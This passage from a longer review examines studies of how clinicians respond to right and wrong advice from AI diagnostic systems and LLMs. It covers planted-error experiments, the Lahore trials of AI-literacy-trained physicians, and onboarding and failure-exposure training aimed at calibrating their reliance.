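Clinicians do not always resist wrong advice so firmly. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, participants, mostly nurses, judged short written cases. They reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The nurses may have had no easy way to check recommendations about unfamiliar cases, whereas dermatologists classify skin lesions as part of their job and have their own opinion of each image.

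Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, made their experiment more realistic. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each treated six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses recommended by a supposed AI. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

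The clinicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues report in the abstract that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes those who would have asked a senior colleague. The researchers acknowledge that the unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot. Because nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis, a physician who stops a safe dose has not necessarily made a mistake.

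Still, stopping 29% of safe doses could be a serious problem in practice. If 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians reacted as they did in the simulator, then out of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe doses and 287 of the 990 safe ones.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Researchers can also let a real system make its own mistakes. This gives them less control over which cases go wrong, but the errors are the kind that clinicians will meet in practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients in April and May 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, suggested diagnoses to the doctors in 140 of them. In the other 120, it ran without showing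 the doctors its suggestions.

The consultations with hidden suggestions give an estimate of how often doctors agree with a wrong AI by coincidence. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and the doctors could see it, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When they couldn't see it, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). Many of the doctors who seemed to be misled by the AI would probably have made the same mistake without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimated the difference at 17 percentage points, with a range from −3 to 37, so it could be zero. Overall, the assistant helped, with the right diagnosis among the doctors' three suggestions in 75% of consultations with it and 65% without it.

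Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, also planted no errors. They compared physicians' reliance on two versions of an LLM, one without tools and an agentic one that used tools such as literature searches and medical calculators. Physicians could see the agentic version's steps. For a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma, the version without tools recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. The agentic version found in a guideline that adenosine is dangerous for people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead.

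Both versions were OpenAI's o3, which Yan and colleagues queried in June 2025 and which is old by now. Three physicians ranked their answers to 315 cases, along with a third answer from GPT-4o, according to which they would be most willing to adopt. Yan and colleagues called it over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first and algorithm aversion when she ranked a right answer second or third. Their percentages imply roughly these totals:

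| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | about 205 | about 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first ("over-reliance") | 49 (24%) | 67 (27%) |
| Right answers | about 110 | about 70 |
| Right answers not ranked first ("aversion") | 5 (5%) | 37 (53%) |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the agentic version was much better at reducing both over-reliance and aversion. But their statistical test pooled the two, and most of the difference came from aversion. The difference in over-reliance, 24% versus 27%, is small enough to be due to chance.

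The aversion figures partly reflect the ranking method, which allowed only one answer per case to come first. If both versions of o3 gave the right answer, at least one had to count as a case of aversion, even if the physician would have used either. If all three answers were wrong, one had to count as over-reliance. A physician who ranked the answers at random would show 33% over-reliance and 67% aversion for every model. So the 53% aversion figure is not evidence that physicians would reject most of the plainer model's right answers if they saw them alone.

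The physicians ranked the agentic answer first far more often when it was right (95%) than when it was wrong (24%), so they could often tell the difference when they saw two alternatives beside it. A doctor who asks one chatbot one question has no other answers to compare. The physicians also didn't record their own answers before seeing the AI answers, so it's impossible to calculate RAIR or RSR.

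### Whether experience protects

The mammogram experiment suggests that experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but that experienced clinicians still make many errors. Other experiments suggest that experience often makes clinicians follow less advice, whether right or wrong. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI slightly less, and lower trust was associated with rejecting more advice, both right and wrong. The AI improved accuracy by about one percentage point both for dermatologists with more than five years of experience and for those with less.

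Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found something similar with a working AI system. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts, looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser and colleagues report that the endoscopists disregarded right advice in 16% of decisions, but this is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was wrong. In the 240 cases where the endoscopist was wrong alone and the AI was right, she stayed wrong in 154, or 64%. Their counts also allow a comparison by expertise:

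| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 509/752 (68%) | 201/282 (71%) |
| RAIR | 70/183 (38%) | 16/57 (28%) |
| RSR | 37/52 (71%) | 13/18 (72%) |
| Right with AI | 562/752 (75%) | 208/282 (74%) |

The experts were no better at resisting wrong advice and took correct advice less often, so they lost their small lead. This is weak evidence because their RSR comes from only four experts and 18 cases, but it doesn't suggest that expertise made them better judges of the AI.

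*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) compared how professors, senior residents and junior residents responded when their first diagnosis of an ear image differed from the AI's. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 34% of these cases, senior residents in 16% and junior residents in 20%. After rejecting it, professors ended up right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in only 8 of 48. Professors therefore rejected the advice more often than senior residents but were no more likely to be right when they did. The AI was so accurate that all three groups would have done better to accept more of its advice.

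Inexperienced clinicians can also make up for their weaker judgement by asking for help. In Festor and colleagues' simulations, junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior physicians 28%. Juniors stopped or asked for a second opinion on 94% of unsafe doses and seniors on 91%, so the two groups were about equally safe. This works only if a senior colleague is available, and that colleague may be too sure of their own opinion.

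### Which way planted errors bias the results

A hospital cannot use any of these percentages to predict how often its own staff will follow wrong advice, because the experiments differ from practice in several ways, some of which raise the percentages and others lower them.

Experimenters plant errors much more often than real systems make serious ones. Dratsch and colleagues' system was wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms, and in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, half of the cases contained errors. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a 2024 study of a real AI system, includes only 371 readings in which the AI's estimate was off by more than 80 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 176,130 in which it was off by less than 20. The large errors made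 radiologists' own estimates about 17 points worse on average.

Experiments exaggerate the total harm from wrong advice if they include it more often than clinicians would see it in practice. For example, if inexperienced radiologists are right 80% of the time with right advice and 20% with wrong advice, they will be right about 62% of the time overall when 30% of the advice is wrong, but 77% when only 5% is wrong. But frequent errors may make participants suspicious, so that they catch a larger share of the errors than clinicians who rarely see a system fail.

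Experiments with imaginary patients probably overstate how readily clinicians accept wrong advice. Mistakes harm nobody, so participants may put in less effort, and they usually can't examine the patient, look up earlier scans or ask a colleague. But these experiments tend to leave out the interruptions and time pressure that make checking harder in a hospital. The physicians in Festor and colleagues' study, for example, had no time limit.

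Simulated systems may also make different mistakes from real ones, which often fail on cases that people also find hard. In Roser and colleagues' videos, endoscopists working alone were wrong in 55% of the cases that the AI got wrong and 27% of those it got right. If researchers plant errors in easy cases, or plant extreme errors such as a dangerous dose, clinicians will catch more of them than they would in practice.

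In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), doctors classified deposits in neck arteries with help from the LLM DeepSeek-R1. Junior doctors went from right to wrong in 33 of 800 readings (4%). Most of these errors were between neighbouring categories, often because the written report was ambiguous. A doctor who would stop an extreme dose in a simulator could easily accept a classification that is wrong by one category.

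## Randomised trials with physicians trained in AI

If clinicians accept wrong advice from AI, an obvious remedy is to teach them about its errors before they use it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan have run three randomised trials in which every physician had already taken a course of this kind. The first two produced striking results, but these are weaker evidence about training than some accounts suggest.

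### Physicians with and without an LLM

The AI literacy course covered the abilities and limits of LLMs, how to write prompts, and how to judge the output critically. LUMS says this included recognising when the AI gets things wrong. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration of the first trial, set a minimum of 10 hours of training, but LUMS says all participants completed 20.

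*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. After the course, the researchers randomly divided 60 licensed physicians into two groups and gave them 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. Both groups could use conventional resources, and one could also use GPT-4o. Graders scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

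Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the LLM averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. On average, they would have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged, which looks like under-reliance, but the marking scheme makes this less certain. In Akhtar's registration, the top diagnosis earned at most two marks, while the next steps earned up to six and the supporting and opposing evidence earned more. An LLM can list evidence and next steps in seconds, while a busy physician may reach the right diagnosis but write down only half of her reasons. Some of the LLM's lead, and some of the 27.5 points, may therefore come from fuller answers rather than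 better diagnoses.

LUMS reports that the physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patients' circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed.

### Physicians who saw planted errors

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. This time all 44 physicians could look at GPT-4o's recommendations for six vignettes. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three vignettes. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the planned errors as subtle but serious mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

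| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three vignettes without planted errors, so they understate the errors' effect on the other three. If the errors had no effect on the clean vignettes, and all six were about equally difficult, physicians scored roughly 62% for their top diagnosis on the flawed ones, about 29 points below the other group. Physicians could choose not to consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group consulted it. If only those physicians could be misled, their scores on the flawed vignettes fell by about 40 points.

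Still, this group did not always copy the top diagnosis they were shown. If every planted error made that diagnosis wrong, a physician who always copied it would have scored about 50% overall, well below the group's 76.1%.

Like the mammogram experiment, this trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap was due to harm from wrong advice and how much to the lack of correct advice.

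The scores also can't be compared with those from the first trial to show that physicians had improved. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), an early registration of the second trial, gave the top diagnosis at most two marks, as in the first trial. MedPath's copy gives it up to 18, and at most one mark for each next step. Under that scheme, a physician who gets a single diagnosis wrong loses most of the marks for the case.

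### Why neither trial measures the effect of training

In both trials, randomisation took place after the course. The first trial randomised access to an LLM, and the second randomised whether the LLM's advice contained errors. Neither randomised the course itself, so the trials don't show how untrained physicians would have done.

The planted errors lowered the trained physicians' scores by 14 points. Whether the course reduced the harm depends on how much the same errors would have lowered untrained physicians' scores. If that drop would have been 25 points, the course prevented a lot of harm, and if it would have been 14, the course prevented none. The drop could even have been 8 points, which would mean the course increased the harm, because showing physicians how capable an LLM is and giving them hours of practice with it may make them more willing to consult and believe it. The trial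 does show that physicians are still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI literacy training, which is useful for any hospital that was counting on a course to solve the problem.

In the abstract of a talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026), one of the researchers, credits the gain of 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention", although the physicians who scored 42.6% had taken the same course. Qazi also writes that wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points "relative to unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had GPT-4o without the planted errors. The difference matters because a fall below unassisted physicians would mean that the physicians given wrong advice were better off without the AI.

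Cusacovich and colleagues write that recent work suggests stronger benefits when LLM support comes with AI-literacy training. A comparison with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) appears to support this. That study tested 50 American physicians without such a course, and access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores. The median was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it.

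The gain from using an LLM was much larger in Lahore, at 27.5 points, than in the United States, but training may not be the reason. The trained physicians in Lahore scored 71% with an LLM, no higher than the untrained Americans did. The groups without an LLM differed far more, scoring 43% in Lahore and 74% in the United States, so the Lahore physicians had much more room to improve. The two trials also used different models, physicians and graders. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain even if the course had no effect.

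### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raise a different objection to the second trial. They argue that wrong information from a colleague also harms a physician's reasoning, so a fall in scores after wrong advice is not necessarily a problem with automation. How a physician should respond to an AI depends on whether it is more accurate than she is and whether the two make different mistakes.

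*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians whether they were told it came from an AI or from a fellow radiologist. The study of physicians in Lahore had no group that saw ChatGPT's errors under a colleague's name, so it cannot show that the physicians gave those errors special weight because they came from ChatGPT.

This is a fair criticism of the trial's title, but it would not reassure a hospital much. An LLM may give the same wrong answer to every doctor who describes the same symptoms, whereas a colleague advises only a few people and can say how sure she is. Physicians can also trust an LLM's advice too much even if they are just as credulous towards each other.

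The second part of the objection, which seems more important, concerns how much weight the advice deserves. There are four possible situations, based on accuracy and how much the mistakes overlap. In the invented figures below, a doctor and an AI judge the same 100 cases. The better of the two is right in 85 and the other in 70.

| Situation | Only the doctor right | Only the AI right | Right answers from always following the better one | Right answers from always picking whoever is right |
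|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better, mistakes overlap | 0 | 15 | 85 | 85 |
| AI better, mistakes differ | 15 | 30 | 85 | 100 |
| Doctor better, mistakes overlap | 15 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Doctor better, mistakes differ | 30 | 15 | 85 | 100 |

When the AI is better than the doctor and she would also have made every mistake it makes, she does best by following it every time. She would then get the worst possible score for over-reliance, like clinician C. When she is better and the AI shares all her mistakes, she can ignore it. She gains from learning to tell good advice from bad only when each of them gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. Even then, she should lean towards whichever is usually better.

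The first Lahore trial seems to belong in the second row. GPT-4o was better on average, but physicians beat it in nearly a third of cases, so combining them could help. In the second trial, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy to about 50% and chose errors that doctors should catch. That probably moved the physicians who saw these errors into the last row without their knowing it. Their readiness to accept GPT-4o's advice may have been reasonable for the GPT-4o they had used during the course.

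The objection therefore holds against the conclusion that trained physicians generally rely on LLMs too much. The first trial, if anything, suggests the opposite. The objection is weaker against the narrower finding that these physicians accepted errors they could have caught. If trained physicians can identify the errors, accepting them is a failure of checking, however accurate the AI is on average. But this assumption rests on the researchers' own judgement of the vignettes. They could have tested it by including a group without AI or by recording what each physician thought before seeing the advice.

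Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, the trial was also a poor test of whether a course can teach physicians to anticipate the mistakes an LLM typically makes. A physician who has learned that GPT-4o tends to overlook warning signs could watch for that, but this would not help her spot an inserted error of a different kind. She would have to recognise it from her years of medical training, and 20 hours on LLMs may add little to that.

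### Courses followed by a test

Medical schools have begun to teach the same material. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 185 second-year students who had not yet started clinical placements. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who had done worst at first gained most, but they also had the most room to improve. Some students might have changed their rankings on a second look even without AI. Everyone attended the lecture, so the pilot cannot show whether the lecture helped.

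Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. The answers don't seem to show this, because the AI had probably influenced both groups and both were right to say so. To find out whether students can tell the difference, researchers would have to ask them whether the AI made their answers better or worse.

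In a larger study, *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (2026), Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues gave 326 physicians from 39 countries a test without AI, a 90-minute online course, and then a second test on which they could use GPT-4. Average scores rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. The physicians had both the course and GPT-4 for the second test, so the gain could have come entirely from GPT-4. They also became more confident in AI's accuracy, but the study did not measure whether they could recognise its mistakes.

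Qunaibi and colleagues explain that a control group without the course was impractical because people joined the study for the course. They could have had a random half of the physicians take the AI-assisted test before the course instead of after it. Everyone would still have received the course, and the difference between the halves would have shown what the course added.

Surveys of staff who have already had training cannot replace randomised trials. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026) studied nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses with earlier training in the rules for using AI were more likely to follow the correct procedure for an early-warning system. The association weakened once the researchers adjusted for how well the nurses knew those rules. This would be expected if training worked by teaching nurses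 the rules, but it could also mean that training made no difference. Nurses who sign up for courses may also be more careful to begin with. Random assignment removes this last problem, and it lets researchers measure a course's total effect without working out how the course produces it.

### The trial that nobody has published

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive AI-literacy training or none, then measured how well they rely on the system. The Lahore team's third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited only trained physicians. In August 2026, the French survey *Use, Concerns, and Perspectives on AI in Health Care* still called for studies of how training affects trust calibration.

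Two Chinese trials come close to isolating the effect of training. Lin and Yuan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, plan to randomise all 140 villages in a county in Guizhou. Doctors in half the villages will receive an AI app and training that covers when to use its advice and when not to, while doctors in the other half will carry on as before. Actors posing as patients will visit unannounced, which is a much better test of ordinary practice than a vignette. But the same doctors will receive both the app and the training, so this trial can't separate their effects either.

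The other trial, listed in Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians*, planned to enrol 240 physicians in 2026. It includes brief training on using LLMs safely and sets out to test both access to an LLM, DeepSeek-V4, and training in its use. If some physicians get the LLM with training and others without, comparing them will show whether training improves their decisions. The stated aim is to measure overall decision-making ability, not reliance. However, some participants will submit their answers before consulting the LLM and may then revise them. If the researchers also record the LLM's advice, they could calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) for those participants.

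An experiment in a French school shows that the basic comparison is practical. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave some classes a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail. Two days later, pupils aged 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

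| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately when the prompt was good and did modestly better on the problems. It is less clear that they became better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Their sensitivity on the signal-detection measure was about 0.62, compared with 0.38 for the other pupils, but the difference in how the two groups treated good and poor prompts was small enough to be due to chance. They may partly have become more reluctant to accept any prompt. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Questionnaires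 about AI did not reliably predict what pupils did, which is another reason to measure behaviour.

A convincing trial would randomly assign half of the physicians to an AI-literacy course and the other half to a course of the same length on something else, such as diagnostic reasoning. The second group could take the AI course after the trial. All the physicians would judge the same cases after their assigned course, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. The advice should come from a current model and include mistakes the model made itself. Graders should not know which course each physician took. The main results would be RAIR, RSR and accuracy for each group, so that a course that only made physicians suspicious would not count as a success. Showing some of the advice under a colleague's name would also answer the first part of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection.

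Such a trial would have to be much larger than the ones in Lahore. Suppose each physician judges 40 cases over several sessions, the AI is wrong in four of them, and the physician's first answer is right in three of those four. Suppose also that untrained physicians give up their right answer 40% of the time and that training lowers this to 30%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 350 cases per group in which the AI is wrong and the physician is right at first. That means roughly 120 physicians per group, or nearer 140 because one physician's answers tend to resemble each other. A trial like the second one in Lahore, with 22 physicians per group and three vignettes each in which the AI is wrong, would probably fail to detect a fall smaller than one from 40% to about 14%.

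These numbers are achievable, since Qunaibi and colleagues persuaded 326 physicians to finish two tests and a course. The researchers should also retest the physicians some months later, ideally with a newer model, because a hospital that pays for 20 hours of training needs the benefit to last after the model its staff trained on is replaced.

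## Training by examples, feedback and practised failures

A general course on AI can teach a radiologist that image-reading systems make mistakes, but not that the one in her department tends to miss nodules behind the heart. For that she needs onboarding, which is training before first use that shows where a particular system succeeds and fails. Hawley and colleagues wanted the same kind of training for Patriot missile crews. Most experiments on onboarding have used students or people who signed up online, so their results may not carry over to clinicians.

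Hanhart and Zohar give a reason to expect more from this kind of training than from general courses. They cite a decade of research in which teaching doctors about cognitive biases, critical thinking or reflection brought no consistent gain in diagnostic accuracy. The exception was deliberate reflection, in which a doctor reviews the features of a case that support the leading diagnosis and those that count against it. They think this works because it makes doctors use specific knowledge about the case. By the same reasoning, a clinician who uses AI needs to know how the system was trained, where it fails and how her patient compares with the patients in its training data. The research was about reasoning without AI, so it is indirect evidence, but it is consistent with the Lahore trial, in which physicians accepted planted errors after 20 hours of general training.

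### What pathologists asked about a new system

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do well, and its "point of view". Pathologists often disagree about borderline tumours, so they wanted to know which way the system leaned, as they would with a colleague giving a second opinion.

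For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaborative Decision Making*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about a system that assesses stroke patients' exercises. The participants wanted accuracy figures, something to compare them with, and a chance to try the system themselves.

Writing the training material can also help the developers. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues report that preparing this material for a prostate-cancer system changed their team's understanding of what users needed. This is plausible because a team has to find out where its system fails before it can describe those failures.

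Interviews show what clinicians want to know, which may differ from what improves their decisions. An MIT group has tested a fact sheet inspired by *Hello AI* and a more extensive type of training.

### Lessons about where an AI fails

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) reports the group's earlier experiment, which used questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music, and always wrong on others. Fifty online workers each answered nine practice questions, saw whether they and the AI were right, looked at similar examples and wrote down a lesson. For each of 15 new questions, they then chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing the AI's answer first.

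Only 25 of the 50 trained workers wrote accurate lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8 on a 100-point measure of how well answers matched the correct wording, while the other 25 scored 53.5. But people who work out the right lesson may be better at answering questions anyway. All 50 together scored 58.2, about the same as the 57.6 scored by an untrained group, although the untrained workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers.

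Even the workers who wrote accurate lessons made poor use of them. When they let the AI answer, they scored only 53.4, slightly above the 46.7 the AI would have scored across all the questions. They would have scored close to 100 if they had let it answer only on the topics it was good at. A trainee who can say where a system fails may therefore still not act on that knowledge, and a written quiz at the end of a course would not reveal this.

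Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, stopped asking trainees to work out the lessons. Their software, IntegrAI, finds the patterns and writes the descriptions. One of their tasks was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, and the method had four steps:

1. Twenty-five people judged photographs with and without the AI. The researchers recorded their answers and when they chose to use the AI's.
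2. The software placed similar photographs close together on a kind of map and searched it for groups in which people relied on the AI too much or too little.
3. An LLM described each group in words. The software then looked for photographs that the description wrongly covered or wrongly left out, and the LLM used them to revise it.
4. New participants learned about the groups one at a time, through examples with feedback.

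The software chooses groups by how many mistakes a simple rule would prevent:

gain = mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make by following the rule

In an invented example, people make 12 mistakes on 40 photographs of empty motorways at night, often by taking the AI's answer, and would make only 5 if they judged the photographs themselves. The rule "ignore the AI here" therefore has a gain of 7. A group must also be neither too small nor too large, and the same action must be best for most of its photographs. This method looks for errors in people's reliance rather than errors by the AI. If the AI often fails on a kind of photograph but everyone already ignores it there, a lesson would not reduce people's mistakes.

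The revision in step 3 matters because the first description is often too broad. In one example, the LLM described a group as motorways at night in various weather. When given an example of a busy city street that resembled this description but was not in the group, it added to the description that the group's roads had little traffic.

In each lesson, the trainee judged a photograph with the AI's answer on the screen, then learned whether her answer and the AI's were right. Next she read which group the photograph belonged to, how accurate people and the AI were in that group, and whether to use or ignore the AI for such photographs. She could also browse more examples. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

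### Gains on one task and none on another

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the traffic-light task, with 50 online participants in each condition, and on multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Every participant saw a fact sheet with the AI's overall accuracy, its accuracy on some kinds of cases, and the source of its training data. Some also saw the rules on screen as they worked.

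| Correct answers | Traffic lights | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, fact sheet only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Fact sheet and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Fact sheet and rules on the screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Fact sheet, lessons and rules on the screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic-light task, lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points over the fact sheet alone. People and the AI were about equally accurate on this task, so using the AI more could not by itself have raised accuracy much. People probably became better at choosing when to use it, though Mozannar and colleagues did not measure this separately.

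It is less clear which part of the training helped. Another group, which practised with examples and feedback but got no descriptions, scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than the fact sheet alone, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that the gain did not come just from getting used to the task. But 80.4% was not significantly worse than 82.6% either, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

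On the multiple-choice questions, lessons made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was 20 percentage points more accurate than people, so there was less to gain from knowing when to ignore it, and its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which already gave people a reason to doubt it. Showing rules on the screen without lessons seemed to make results worse. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.8%, although this could be chance, and each question took about six seconds longer. People shown the rules also chose the AI's answer less often (34% of the time instead of 40%), which is usually a mistake when the AI is much more accurate than they are.

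These results are encouraging for image reading, where clinicians and systems are often close in accuracy and fail on different cases, but less so for LLMs that outperform the doctors who use them. Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* calls the method a "customised radiology onboarding system" that teaches clinicians, but no clinician took part in these experiments. In that article, David Sontag, one of the researchers, only suggests that doctors might one day do similar training.

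### Letting trainees meet failures

Psychologists in Berlin have tested a simpler kind of training, in which an automated aid sometimes fails during practice. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the software recorded exactly what they had checked.

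In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an automated diagnostic aid. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. It is much less certain whether seeing failures affected how often people followed wrong advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants in that experiment, or five people, followed a wrong diagnosis, which is too few to compare the groups with any confidence.

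In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether practice with one kind of failure protects against another. They warned all the participants, who were engineering students, that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults during training. When it first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had also practised. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

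Practising with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The students came to doubt the alarm without doubting the diagnosis, an example of what Lee and See call specificity in trust. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each function. For an AI that reads images, that means including both nodules it missed and harmless shadows it marked.

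The difference in omission errors disappeared the second time the aid missed a fault, when 22% of the students without practice overlooked it. These students seem to have learned nearly as much from one real failure as the others had from training. In a hospital, that first failure would involve a patient, which is a good reason for clinicians to experience one in training first.

Manzey and colleagues later tested how long the effect of one failure lasts. All 88 engineering students in their study received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct ones, and half had also received one at the start. Overall, 9 of the 44 students with no earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had experienced one (5%).

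| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, about two hours of work, the groups differed by only one student. The numbers are so small that this may be chance, but the result is still poor evidence that the protection lasts.

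An early failure had a more lasting effect on checking than on trust. In the longer sessions, students who had met an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the other students. The first group's trust slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking hardly changed. A trainer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have thought the lesson was wearing off.

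Checking did not always prevent errors, however. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A radiologist could likewise open an earlier scan because the protocol requires it and barely take it in. Counting how often trainees open such scans would overstate how well they check, so trainers also need to count how many wrong results the trainees catch.

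Clinicians also need other evidence to check an AI's result against. Hanhart and Zohar describe Lebovitz and colleagues' observations in three radiology departments. Radiologists in only one of them properly investigated AI results that conflicted with their own reading. They were reading chest CT scans, which let them move between slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. Radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost none of these options, and they tended to accept or dismiss the AI's result without much investigation. Training in checking would probably help them less.

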